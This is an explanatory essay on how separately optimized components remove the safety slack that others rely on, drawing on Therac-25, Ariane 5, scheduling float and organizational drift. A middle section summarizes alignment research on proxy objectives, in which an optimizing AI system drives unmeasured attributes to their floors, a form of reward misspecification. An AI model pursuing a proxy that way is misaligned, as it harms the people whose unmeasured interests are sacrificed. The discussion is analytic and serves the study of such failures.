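# How separately optimized components use up the safety slack that other components silently rely on

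## What slack is, and how one part comes to rely on another's

Slack is the distance between a component's current state and the limit at which something fails. A component is any part of a larger system that one team can change and measure separately, such as a database, a machine-learning model, a software service or a step in which a person reviews the output. Different teams usually look after different components and improve them separately, for example by making them faster or cheaper. Slack is an obvious thing to cut because it costs money and mostly sits idle, but another component may depend on it without anyone having written that down. In that case, the cut improves the team's own measurements while making the whole system easier to break.

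An upstream component produces something that a downstream component uses, as when a language model produces answers that a safety filter then checks. AI systems contain many such links. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) count data pipelines, training workflows, user interfaces and logs among the parts of an AI system, along with the people who buy, review and approve it. One lesson they take from decades of research into industrial accidents is that accidents can happen while every component meets its specification. A high benchmark score describes one component but doesn't show what the other components need from it.

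### Three forms of slack

Spare capacity is slack in the form of resources that the normal load does not need. A database that can answer 1,000 queries a second and normally receives 600 has spare capacity for 400 more each second.

Redundancy is a second means of doing the same job if the first fails. If a building needs 50 litres of water a second and has two pumps that can each deliver 50, either pump can fail and the building will still have enough water.

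Tolerance is the range of inputs or errors that a component can handle. If a scanner can still read a label with 5% of its characters smudged, and the labels it scans normally have 1% smudged, it can handle another four percentage points of smudging.

Engineers can trade one form of slack for another. A program that checks every input for impossible values tolerates more errors, but the checks use processor time that would otherwise be spare. Engineers can also give up tolerance to preserve spare capacity, as they did in the Ariane 5 rocket.

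### Private and shared slack

Project planners track slack unusually carefully because theirs is time, which anyone can count. They call it float. Suppose a team wants to release a small model. Cleaning the data takes 3 days, and training takes another 4 and cannot begin until the data is clean. A legal review runs at the same time and takes 10 days. The team releases the model when both training and review are done, on day 10.

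| Task | Waits for | Length | Earliest finish | Free float | Total float |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | nothing | 3 days | day 3 | 0 days | 3 days |
| Training | cleaning | 4 days | day 7 | 3 days | 3 days |
| Legal review | nothing | 10 days | day 10 | 0 days | 0 days |

The two kinds of float in the table follow *Definitions of Total Float and Free Float* from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes. Total float is the time a task can slip before the project's finish date moves. Free float is the time it can slip before the next task moves. Planners calculate free float by subtracting the task's earliest finish from the next task's earliest start, according to a scheduling guide from FDOT, Florida's transport department. Cleaning ends on day 3 and training could start on day 3, so cleaning has no free float.

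Cleaning and training each show three days of total float, but they are the same three days. If cleaning overruns by three days, the release date is still safe and the cleaning team has delayed nothing that its manager tracks. But training now starts on day 6 with no float left, so one failed run delays the release. The training team can use its three days of free float without delaying any later task, but an overrun in cleaning can use them up first. GAO mentions a stricter measure, independent float, which is the time a task could lose even if its predecessors had run late, and for training it is zero.

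GAO's *Float Management* warns that a task that consumes total float leaves later tasks no room to slip. Construction lawyers have argued over who owns the float. According to HSF Kramer's *Legal terms explained float in construction contracts*, the main authority is a 1999 case, Ascon v McAlpine, in which the court found that float belongs to the project if the contract doesn't specify an owner. In practice, whoever needs the float first can use it, unless the parties have agreed otherwise in writing. *Preallocation of Total Float in the Application of a Critical Path Method* points out that under these rules, the party that meets a critical delay late in the project is more likely to be held responsible for the whole overrun, even though others may have used up the float months before.

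If the planner leaves out a link between tasks, the scheduling software will calculate float that does not exist. GAO's *Common Barriers to Valid Float* describes an air traffic programme at the US Federal Aviation Administration, where 325 of the 481 remaining activities showed more than 1,000 days of float. Planners had tied most of them to a distant final milestone. According to the schedule, "test and deploy" could slip by 1,280 days without harm.

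### Four conditions for silent reliance

Most systems have nothing like a complete chart of who is waiting for whom. Reliance on slack can then build up unseen. Component B silently relies on the slack of component A when four things are true:

1. B needs A's slack to stay above some level in order to work safely.
2. No specification, test or alarm records that need.
3. The people who own A can reduce the slack.
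4. The measures by which they judge A do not register the loss.

The database, for example, can handle 1,000 queries a second and normally receives 600. A reporting service that uses it keeps recent results in memory. When the service restarts, it loses those results and sends an extra 300 queries a second for ten minutes to reload them. This happens a few times a year and has never caused trouble, so nobody has written it down. The database team then moves to a smaller machine that can handle 800 queries a second. The normal load still fits, ordinary response times stay the same and the monthly bill drops. The next time the reporting service restarts, the load rises to 900 queries a second, which is more than the new machine can handle. The database falls behind, and so does everything else that uses it. This happens faster if the system is tightly coupled, meaning that nobody has time to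 step in before a problem in one part reaches the next.

The reporting service needed 300 of the 400 spare queries, so those 300 were the relied-on slack. The other 100 were waste as far as this service was concerned, and the team could have moved to a 900-query machine without harm. The team cut too much because nothing it could see showed how much was safe to cut.

Several components can rely on the same slack, each as if it were the only one. Suppose a second service restarts in the same way as the first. Each needs 300 queries, which fits within the 400 spare, but after a power cut both restart together and need 600. An owner who finds one dependent service and leaves 300 queries for it therefore still needs to check for others.

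Each condition in the definition matters. If the owners cannot change the slack, relying on it may be unwise, but no optimization will take it away. If the database team tracks its worst-case headroom as well as its bill, someone will at least see the headroom fall from 400 to 200 and may ask who relies on it. A routine test that restarts the reporting service against the new machine would expose the problem before it affected any customer.

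### Hyrum's law

A team can come to rely on another team's slack without deciding to. Hyrum Wright, an engineer who worked on Google's shared code libraries, noticed that even the simplest change to a library could break a distant program, although the library still did everything its contract promised. Engineers call the generalization Hyrum's law. As quoted in *Undefined Behavior in C and C++* (2026), the law is that once a system has enough users, the promises in its contract stop mattering, and "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody".

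One component comes to rely on another's slack gradually. A programmer may write code that depends on a component returning its results in alphabetical order, though the component's documentation promises no order. Nothing goes wrong, so nobody writes the dependency down, and a year later nobody remembers it. Users rely on slack in the same way when they see that a service answers faster than it has to, or accepts badly formed requests it could reject, and build on that behavior. Machine-learning teams encounter the same problem when undeclared consumers use a model's output.

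The law is a rule of thumb from one very large company, and its condition about the number of users matters, because a component with three users will collect far fewer accidental dependents than a library with thousands. *Implicit, Yet Impactful* (2026), a study of hidden, unrecorded dependencies in Java projects, found 22.72% of them open to breaking changes as library versions drift. Developers eventually resolved 36.38%, mostly without intending to. The study counts dependence on whole libraries, which is cruder than dependence on another component's spare capacity and easier to find by reading the code. If developers miss the cruder kind this often, they probably miss the subtler kind at least as often.

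### Writing the need down

Engineers can instead make this reliance explicit with an assume-guarantee contract, which states what a component may assume about its surroundings and what it must provide whenever those assumptions hold. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) compares the content to what a datasheet usually holds. A component meets its contract if "assumptions imply guarantees" is true of it, so the contract requires nothing of the component when its surroundings break the assumptions.

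Their worked example is an automatic emergency brake with three parts. A supervisor issues speed commands, the vehicle carries them out, and a predictor calculates how far away the obstacle will be in one second. The vehicle's contract guarantees an actual speed within 0.5 metres per second of the command, as long as the commands stay within set limits. The designers want at least 1 metre of clearance after the next second. With an obstacle 5 metres ahead, the car may travel at no more than 4 metres per second, so the supervisor may command no more than 3.5. The difference of 0.5 metres per second allows for the vehicle's tracking error, which the supervisor's designers know to subtract because it is in the contract.

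Now suppose the vehicle team fits a cheaper actuator that follows commands only to within 1 metre per second. A command of 3.5 can produce a speed of 4.5 and leave half a metre of clearance. The vehicle team might see only a lower parts bill in its own measures. With contracts in place, the engineers find the problem before anyone drives the car, because the substitution fails a formal test called refinement. To pass, a replacement must accept every situation that the old part accepted and deliver at least as much in each, and the looser actuator delivers less.

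A contract protects only the behavior that someone thought to include in it. Hyrum's law concerns what a component does but doesn't guarantee. According to Narter and colleagues, engineers could previously compute the contract of an assembled system only in logics that can't express time. This was a limitation because much slack depends on the order and timing of events. Narter and colleagues' method handles a useful class of requirements about sequences of events, but its results are sometimes stricter or looser than the exact answer.

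### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals installed eleven of them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, some of them fatal. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

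Two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, grew out of designs that could run without a computer. Adding a computer made them more convenient to use, but they still relied on hardware for safety. On the Therac-20, independent circuits monitored electron-beam scanning, and mechanical interlocks guarded against unsafe operation. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start, gave software a larger role in safety, and chose not to duplicate all the hardware protections. It also reused software routines from both older machines.

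In one of the faults, the operator typed in the type of beam and its energy, and the software then spent about eight seconds setting the machine's magnets. If the operator corrected the entry within those eight seconds, one part of the program missed the change while another part acted on it. The beam parameters could then be set for one treatment and the turntable for another, and the software apparently did not check for the mismatch. The fault occurred only when the operator typed quickly, as practised operators did. After one of the two accidents in Tyler, Texas, AECL's own measurements indicated a dose of 25,000 rads.

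The Therac-20 had the same fault. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, used one to train students. He had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class arrived, sometimes three times a week, and that the problem then stopped for months. New students make a lot of odd corrections at the keyboard, and after the Tyler accidents Borger experimented and found that certain editing sequences coincided with the blown fuses. The software was making the dangerous error, but the hardware kept the beam from turning on, so the bug was only a nuisance on that machine.

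This case meets all four conditions. The software relied on the interlocks, which were slack in the form of redundancy. Nobody had recorded this reliance. The only sign of it was a series of blown fuses that looked like an electrical nuisance, and AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the two machines shared routines. AECL was free to leave the interlocks out. Its measures could not detect the loss of protection, because its March 1983 safety analysis excluded residual software errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. The analysis also put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justification.

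Leveson and Turner say that companies in general were coming to see hardware interlocks as not worth the expense, or were putting more faith in software, but they do not document which was AECL's reason. They also object to single-cause explanations, and list poor software practice and slow reporting among the other causes. The software came to rely on the interlocks because they hid the errors that would have made someone fix the code. This is not quite Hyrum's law, since no programmer saw the interlocks at work and chose to rely on them.

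A clinic in Vancouver had added an extra interlock to its Therac-25. AECL called the interlock redundant, but the machine's users disagreed at a meeting in 1986. AECL's eventual corrections included hardware that could shut down the beam independently of the software. More than two decades later, Leveson observed in the retrospective *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

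### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its launch on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's attitude and movement. Engineers had taken this unit almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

One routine in its software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 the routine kept running for some 40 seconds after lift-off so that controllers could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the engineers kept it for commonality with Ariane 4. The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can hold values only up to 32,767. On Ariane 4's flight path the number could not get near that limit in those 40 seconds.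 Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the conversion failed and the unit shut itself down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran the same software and had stopped for the same reason a moment earlier. The main computer then read diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not happened.

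All three forms of slack appear here. The second unit provided redundancy, but only against random hardware faults. The gap between the velocity figure and the 16-bit limit was tolerance. The unit's computer also had spare capacity, because the designers had capped its workload at 80%. Protecting a conversion against overflow takes processing time. The designers' analysis found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they judged those three to be physically limited or to have a large margin of safety. The board heard that they hadn't protected all seven because of the workload target. To keep a fifth of the processor's capacity free, the team gave up tolerance, which was a reasonable trade-off on Ariane 4.

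The code relied on Ariane 4's gentle early flight path, and the people who planned the new trajectory used up that slack. They ran many simulated flights, but because of a 1992 decision to leave out the hardware, they used software in place of the real inertial units. The simulations could therefore confirm the new trajectory but couldn't show its effect on the alignment routine.

The Ariane 5 case is less clear-cut than the Therac-25 on whether the reliance was written down. The project partners had agreed, at several contractual levels, which variables to leave unprotected, so some people knew about the assumption. But the board found no justification for it in the source code, and judged that the volume of documents had obscured it from outside reviewers, though not deliberately. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory data out of the unit's specification. By 1996 the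 reliance was no longer recorded where a reviewer would see it or a test would expose it, so it was silent in practice, if only just.

In *Design by Contract*, the computer scientists Jézéquel and Meyer used the crash to argue that programmers should state such conditions in the code itself, as contracts. Another version of the article, *Put it in the contract*, says that doing so would probably have prevented the crash, and concludes: "Reuse without a contract is sheer folly." (Meyer's company, EiffelSoft, sold a language with such statements built in.) The board's findings partly support this argument. The board said that a declaration of the unit's operating limits, which it wanted to make mandatory for every mission-critical device, would have exposed the conflict with the new trajectory. But a written limit still has to be compared with the right data, and the partners had left the data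 out. If a check had first failed in flight, it would have raised another error, and the unit was specified to switch off in response to errors.

### A part used beyond its rating

Some failures only look like silent reliance. Suppose a power supply has a published rating of 500 watts but happens to be built well enough to deliver 650. A customer uses it for years to run equipment that draws 600 watts. Then the maker switches to cheaper parts, new units fail at 550 watts, and the customer's equipment shuts down.

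The customer needed slack in the power supply, the maker was able to cut it, and the maker's tests at 500 watts showed no change. But the datasheet gave the limit and the equipment labels gave the power draw, so anyone who added up the labels would have found that the total was 100 watts over the limit. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) likens assume-guarantee contracts to component datasheets, and in those terms the customer had broken the assumptions that the maker's guarantee depended on.

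The damage is the same either way, and Hyrum's law predicts that plenty of customers will overload the part whatever the datasheet says, but the remedy is different. This customer could have prevented the failure by comparing two numbers. The database team had no number to read, because the reporting service's owners had never worked out that they needed 300 queries a second. A harder case is one where the supplier has published a limit but the user has never measured its own demand. It belongs with the silent cases, because one of the two numbers is missing and reading alone will not find the problem.

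## Why local optimization removes slack that nobody has priced

The database team that moved to a smaller machine did its job well by its own figures, and still broke a service it knew nothing about. A short argument explains why this is a common outcome and not a lapse by one team:

1. The people who run a component optimize it on its own measure.
2. Slack costs something on that measure.
3. Other components' need for the slack appears neither in the measure nor in the constraints that the team has to respect.
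4. So the team removes the slack.

Premise 1 is true of most large organizations, because managers like to judge a team by measures the team can change on its own, such as cost, speed or accuracy. It is false where one person is responsible for both components and bears the consequences if either fails.

Premise 2 holds for servers rented by the hour, but not for capacity that the company has already bought and can't sell. It also fails, at least partly, where slack helps its owner. Spare capacity shortens queues, so a team that has to respond quickly will keep some for its own benefit, and that may unintentionally protect other teams.

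The argument depends most on premise 3, which is also the easiest to make false. Someone can write the need for slack into a specification, or bill the owner whenever the slack turns out to be missing.

The conclusion follows from the three premises only if the team is also skilled and persistent enough to find the slack and remove all of it. The main objections are to this added condition. The argument also doesn't show that the cut does any harm, because it predicts the same cut whether or not anyone needs the slack. The harm depends on the numbers in each case.

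### The server example

Component A runs 100 servers, each costing 1 per day, and needs 60 of them for its own load. Component B normally runs on other machines. On one day in 200 those machines fail, and B moves its work to 25 of A's servers, which is called failover. If A doesn't have 25 to spare, the failure costs the company 20,000.

| Servers kept | Running cost per day | Expected failure cost per day | Total per day |
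|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 85 | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| 84 | 84 | 100 | 184 |
| 60 | 60 | 100 | 160 |

If team A cuts from 100 servers to 60, it saves 40 a day and can report a 40% saving. But the cut also adds an expected loss of 100 a day (20,000 divided by 200), so the company is 60 a day worse off. The best number is 85 servers, because B relied on 25 of A's 40 spare servers and only the other 15 were waste.

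Failure in this example is all or nothing, so a partial cut can be the worst choice. At 84 servers, the company pays for 24 spares and B still fails. If the loss instead grew with the shortage, at 800 for each missing server, each of the 25 spares would save an average of 4 a day at a cost of 1, and 85 servers would still be best.

Keeping the 25 servers costs 25 a day, which is worth paying as long as B fails over more often than once in 800 days. If B failed over only once in 1,000 days, all 40 would be waste and A would be right to cut to 60. A's own records don't show whether B fails over often enough to justify keeping the servers.

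### Why the shadow price is zero

Team A chooses x, the number of servers, to minimize its cost c(x) subject to its own constraints, each written in the form g(x) ≤ 0. Here c(x) = x, and the only constraint is 60 − x ≤ 0, because A has to carry its own load. At the minimum, each constraint has a multiplier λ, which is never negative, and

λ · g(x) = 0.

Mathematicians call this condition complementary slackness. If a constraint has room to spare, its multiplier λ must be zero. The multiplier is the constraint's shadow price, the amount A would save if the constraint were loosened by one unit. A's cost is lowest at 60 servers, where its own-load constraint binds. The shadow price there is 1, because A would save 1 a day if its load needed only 59 servers.

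Let b be the number of servers that B needs at failover, which is 25 in the example. A's constraints don't include the requirement that x be at least 60 + b, so A's lowest possible cost is 60 whatever b is, and the shadow price of B's need in A's problem is zero. If one manager ran both components and required failover to work, the lowest possible cost would be 60 + b, and the shadow price of each server B needs would be 1.

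A zero shadow price usually means the team can safely ignore a limit. If A's building has room for 200 servers, for example, that limit doesn't bind, so its price is zero. B's need also has a price of zero, but only because nobody listed it. The team can't distinguish these cases using its own calculation, and a better optimizer wouldn't help, since it would only reach 60 sooner.

### Why a trial can miss the failure

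A careful team would test the cut first. Suppose A runs on 60 servers for 90 days. If B's bad days are independent of one another, the chance that none falls within the trial is 0.995^90, or about 64%. In nearly two trials out of three, A's report would therefore show 3,600 saved and no failures, although the expected loss over the same period was 9,000. (How long a trial has to run is a question for later.)

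Cutting in small steps doesn't solve this problem. Suppose A's team removes five servers every 30 days. The cuts to 95, 90 and 85 remove only unneeded servers, so they cause no problems. The cut to 80 is the first that would leave B short, but there is an 86% chance that no problem appears in the next 30 days either. If so, the team has seen four months without a problem, and its own evidence gives it good reason to cut to 75.

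Marais (2005), in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, argues that performance and safety appear to conflict because organizations measure performance over the short term but observe safety only indirectly, over the long term. The conflict eases when they look further ahead. The same is true in the server example, where over 2,000 days the cut to 60 saves 80,000, but the company should expect ten failures costing 200,000.

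### Objectives that leave something out

AI alignment researchers, who study how to get AI systems to pursue what people want, have a more general version of this argument. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked what happens when a designer gives a powerful system an objective that includes only some of what the designer cares about.

In their model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, and the designer's utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a cost function that also rises with every attribute rules out states with too much of everything. Each attribute has a minimum value. The system's objective, called the proxy, depends on fewer than L of the attributes and rises with each of those.

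Their first theorem is that if optimization settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the system could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a service that recommends content. The designer values ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. Total utility is highest, at 20, when each value is 5. But community well-being is very hard to measure, so the designer uses the sum of revenue and engagement as a proxy. If diversity and well-being can't go below zero, optimizing the proxy drives both to zero and raises revenue and engagement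 to about 7.07 each. Total utility falls from 20 to 14.1, but the system appears to have improved because the proxy rises from 10 to 14.1.

A's spare servers behave like diversity and well-being. Its measure gives no credit for them, and they end at their floor of zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two conditions to show that the designer ends up worse off, which the first theorem doesn't establish. The first is roughly that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every utility level, the set of states that are feasible under the cost function and have at least that utility must be compact.) The second is that at least one attribute missing from the proxy has a sufficiently low floor. Under these conditions, utility eventually falls to or below any given level, whichever incomplete proxy the designer chose.

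Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* finds these conditions both too weak and too strong. They are too weak because whether optimizing a proxy causes a loss depends on how low the floor is. Suppose two goods, x and y, have a budget of 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, a floor of zero for each, and a true value of x + y. A system that maximizes x alone ends near x = 4.25 and y = 0. That is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each, since the total falls from 6 to 4.25, but a small gain for someone who started with 2 of each. The conditions are too strong because they exclude any utility function with a worst possible value, although optimizing a proxy can plainly do damage under such a function too.

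Neth's replacement, which he calls Actual Balance, is easier to check. It requires that some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. The server example meets this condition because A has spare capacity now, and without it the company would pay 160 a day instead of 100. If B failed over once in 1,000 days, the company would pay only 80 a day without the spare capacity. The condition would then correctly fail, because the spare capacity would be waste.

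Adding the missing attribute to the objective isn't enough if its weight is wrong. Suppose A's measure includes B's failures but counts each as a loss of 2,000 instead of 20,000. The expected loss then looks like 10 a day, which is less than the 25 that the 25 servers cost, so A cuts to 60 as before. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind for objectives that include every attribute but trade them off differently from the people they are meant to serve. They show that some objective that rewards every attribute leads to the state those people like least among all the states where nothing can improve unless something else gets worse. In their example, a restaurant's software is rewarded for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and it sacrifices satisfaction completely. Cross and colleagues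 prove only that such objectives exist, not how often anyone would end up with one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose holding constant every attribute that the proxy omits. Any gain on the proxy is then a real gain, provided the proxy correctly values the attributes it includes. Team A, for example, could keep its 40 spare servers and look for cheaper electricity. They admit that it is hard to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes, and when reliance is silent, the set is unknown. Freezing all the spare capacity would also keep the 15 servers that nobody needs.

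### How this differs from Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Many writers use the name for any harm from optimizing a proxy, which would include everything above, but in its narrower sense the law describes a different fault.

A university department that wants good research may count publications, because the two tend to go together. Once the count becomes the target, staff can split one paper into several, and the count becomes a poor measure of research quality. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that a positive correlation between a proxy and a goal doesn't establish that maximizing one will maximize the other. It adds that not every proxy becomes harmful when it is optimized.

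The server bill measures the cost of servers as accurately after the cut as before, so it doesn't go wrong in this way. The cut harms B's failover, which nobody used the bill to track. Team A therefore needs to add an item to its list, rather than find a better measure of something already on it, as a company with a Goodhart problem would.

Both can occur in the same real case. If A's managers had been treating low cost as a sign of a well-run system, the cut would also have made that sign unreliable.

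### Banks that count on one another

In the server example, A doesn't know about B, but the same problem can occur without ignorance. In *Preference Shocks, Liquidity, and Central Bank Policy* (1987), the economists Bhattacharya and Gale modelled banks that all know they may need cash and still hold too little of it.

Each bank divides its deposits between a liquid asset, which it can turn into cash at any time, and a long-term investment, which pays more but only later. No bank knows in advance how many of its depositors will withdraw early, but the total across all banks is predictable. A bank with few early withdrawals can therefore lend cash to a bank with many, and together they need less cash than if each prepared for its own worst case.

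Suppose there are ten banks. Each needs 10 in cash in a good year and 30 in a bad one, and exactly two of them have a bad year. On its own, each bank would have to hold 30 to be safe. If they pool their cash, they need 140 in total, or 14 each. But a bank that quietly holds only 10 can put the other 4 into a better-paying investment and borrow from the pool if it has a bad year. If every bank does this, the pool holds only 100 of the 140 they need.

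In Bhattacharya and Gale's model, each bank has a reason to rely on the pool while contributing too little to it, because the other banks can't see how much cash it has set aside or how many of its depositors really need money. If they could, they could refuse to lend to a bank that hadn't done its share.

The two cases therefore need different fixes. Telling A's team about B's failover might be enough to save the 25 servers, because the team has no wish to harm B. Each bank would still gain just as much by holding less, even if it knew the pool was short. Engineering teams can end up in the banks' position when several services share one reserve of machines and every team knows that another could keep the spares.

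### Drift in organizations

Few people at work solve minimization problems, but their ordinary adjustments can lead to the same result. Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who had spent decades studying industrial safety, described how in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured all the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The firm goes out of business beyond one boundary, the workload becomes unacceptable beyond another, and the third is the limit of safe performance.

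Inside this space people constantly try small variations, which Rasmussen compared to the random movements of gas molecules. The variations drift in one direction because management pushes to cut costs and staff find easier ways to work. Together, these pressures move work away from the boundaries of bankruptcy and overwork and toward the safety boundary. A safety campaign can counter the drift, but only while somebody keeps it going.

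Hazardous systems usually have several layers of defence, so people don't notice how close they are to an accident. If someone weakens one layer, the others hold and nothing visible happens. How much one person can safely weaken a layer therefore depends on how much other people have already weakened the others. This is the organizational counterpart of the shared float in a project schedule.

Rasmussen's main illustration is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. In his reconstruction, added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had reduced the ship's stability. Operations managers had moved the ship to the Zeebrugge route, where crews had to change their docking procedure, and had put the crews under time pressure. People in different departments had made these decisions at different times, each trying to be cost-effective, and none of them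 could see the whole situation.

Rasmussen's earlier *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management* gives one reason why the people who watch the boundary are often overruled. Organizations optimize on evidence they can see. A successful risk-management department has no visible results, so it is among the first to be cut when money is short.

The crash of Alaska Airlines flight 261 in January 2000 is better documented in numbers than most such cases. A large screw and nut in the tail moved the MD-80's horizontal stabilizer. The thread on the nut wears away without grease, and on this flight the assembly failed and the aircraft fell into the Pacific. Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* tracks two maintenance intervals over the years before the crash, one for greasing the screw and one for measuring the wear.

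| Date | Flight hours between greasings | Flight hours between wear checks |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's early advice | 300–350 | 3,600 |
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | 6,400 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | about 9,550 |

The airline broke no rule by extending the intervals between wear checks, and the regulator agreed to the change. Each extension was a small step from a practice that had caused no trouble. As Dekker points out, the airline could immediately measure the time and money it saved, but it had no comparable figure for the safety it had given up.

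The greasing and wear-check intervals also protected each other, because doing either job frequently made it less dangerous to do the other rarely. Under the manufacturer's early advice, mechanics would have greased the screw at least ten times between checks. By 1996 they would have done so fewer than four times. Technicians didn't have to record the wear they measured, so nobody could have plotted the trend. At the last check, in 1997, the play in the thread was exactly at the permitted limit. A later measurement came out better, and the aircraft went back into service.

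US investigators put more weight than Dekker does on failings in the airline's maintenance and the regulator's oversight. The screw showed no sign of having been adequately greased even at the last scheduled lubrication, so longer intervals between lubrications can't be the whole explanation.

People also move away from the original design for reasons other than cost. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. In *Friendly Fire*, Snook attributes the accident partly to "practical drift", the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Units adapt the general rules to their own daily work, and the adapted rules work well as long as the units have little to do with one another.

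When units have adapted the rules to their own work, the danger comes when they meet, because each still assumes that the others follow the original rules. The orders for northern Iraq required fighters to sweep the no-fly zone before other aircraft entered it. Helicopter crews had got into the habit of entering earlier because it suited their missions, but the F-15 pilots relied on the written rule and expected no friendly aircraft ahead of them. The helicopter crews' compliance had provided a backup in case identification failed, and the pilots did not know that this backup was gone.

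In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey analyzed the same shootdown as a case of inadequate control over safety at each level of the organization. Their analysis puts more of the responsibility on the commanders, who were supposed to notice when practice no longer matched procedure.

All these accounts work backwards from an accident, so they can't show how many organizations drifted for years and then stopped in time. In *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, Morrison and Wears instead turned Rasmussen's picture into a computer simulation of a safety system under pressure to improve its performance. In a variety of scenarios, the simulated organization drifted toward the boundary and ended up "flirting with the margin", as Rasmussen had described. The simulation is a useful check that the forces he described are enough to produce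 the drift without anyone being reckless. But Morrison and Wears built the model from his account, so its results aren't independent evidence that real organizations behave this way.

### Weak optimizers

Theorems about proxies describe what happens when the optimizer has done everything it can, but real teams are busy and lose interest. If A's engineers remove ten servers and then move on, 90 remain and everyone is better off.

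*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives formal support for this objection. In its analysis, a sufficiently capable agent that pursues an imperfect reward brings about a catastrophe unless the reward specification contains an astronomical amount of information. But if the designers limit the agent's capabilities enough, it can do better than the status quo. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law.

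A weak optimizer spares the slack that other components rely on only if it happens to remove the waste first. It does so with identical servers, because it doesn't matter which 15 are removed. But AECL started by removing the hardware interlocks that the Therac-25's software needed. A weak optimizer can also remove a lot of slack if nobody stops it. Alaska Airlines lengthened its greasing interval by a factor of seven or eight in small steps. A company that relies on its teams being too busy to finish optimizing is also relying on a kind of slack, which it will lose when the teams get better tools.

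### Diminishing returns

Optimization sometimes stops by itself, because each further cut saves less than the last or takes more work. A team may decide, for example, that freeing its last few servers isn't worth rewriting a program. But the point where A stops depends on A's own savings and effort, regardless of how much slack B needs. In the server example, the savings don't diminish at all, since the 61st server costs as much as the 100th.

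In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, diminishing returns make the problem worse. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility added by a little more of it, divided by the resources that increase uses up. If this ratio never rises as the attribute grows, and eventually approaches zero, then their harmful result follows under some technical assumptions. Each extra unit of an attribute included in the proxy does the designer less good, while the omitted attributes become scarcer and each further loss does more harm. An optimizer that measures only the proxy continues as long as the proxy increases, even slightly. In the recommendation example, taking attention away from community well-being harms users only a little at first, but a lot by the time none is left.

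Diminishing returns help preserve slack when they appear in the team's own measure and are steep enough that another cut isn't worth making. If only the value to everyone else diminishes, the team has no reason to stop cutting.

### Slack that really is waste

The best-supported objection is that much slack benefits no one. A company that kept every idle server would waste a lot of money and might not be safer. Rasmussen warned that excessive margins tend to deteriorate unpredictably under pressure, and thought it could be safer to work close to a boundary everyone can see. He also expected that working with visible limits would save money compared with operating "blind" behind fixed, over-cautious margins.

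Google's Autopilot is a good example of how local optimization removes slack. Every job in Google's data centres has a memory limit, and if a job exceeds it, the system may kill the job with an out-of-memory error. People who set these limits by hand tend to ask for far more memory than they need, because a crash would embarrass them and someone else pays for the unused memory. Autopilot sets the limits automatically from records of each job's past memory use.

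*Autopilot* (Rzadca et al., 2020) reports that slack, the share of its limit that a job leaves unused, was 46% for jobs with manual limits and 23% for jobs under Autopilot. If premises 1 to 3 held, we would expect the lower slack to cause more crashes. Instead, Autopilot reduced the number of jobs severely affected by out-of-memory errors by a factor of ten.

Premise 3 was false in this case. Autopilot's designers built it both to reduce unused memory and to avoid killing jobs, and it had data on both. It could take memory from jobs that never used it and give more to jobs close to their limits. The people who set limits by hand had less information, so they left a large margin, which wasted memory on most jobs and was still too small for some.

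In the server example, this would mean that Autopilot could distinguish the 15 servers from the 25. Its task was easier than team A's, because memory errors are common enough across a huge number of jobs to learn from, and the job that runs short of memory is the one that crashes. Team A would have to learn from an event that happens once in 200 days and shows up in B's records.

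## Tight coupling, and what lean manufacturing showed about it

A missing reserve does more damage in a tightly coupled system, because trouble spreads before anyone has time to step in. In *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow uses coupling as one half of his theory of why some technologies are prone to accidents. Much of the best evidence on coupling comes from car factories, where managers have deliberately removed reserves for decades.

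### Perrow's two dimensions

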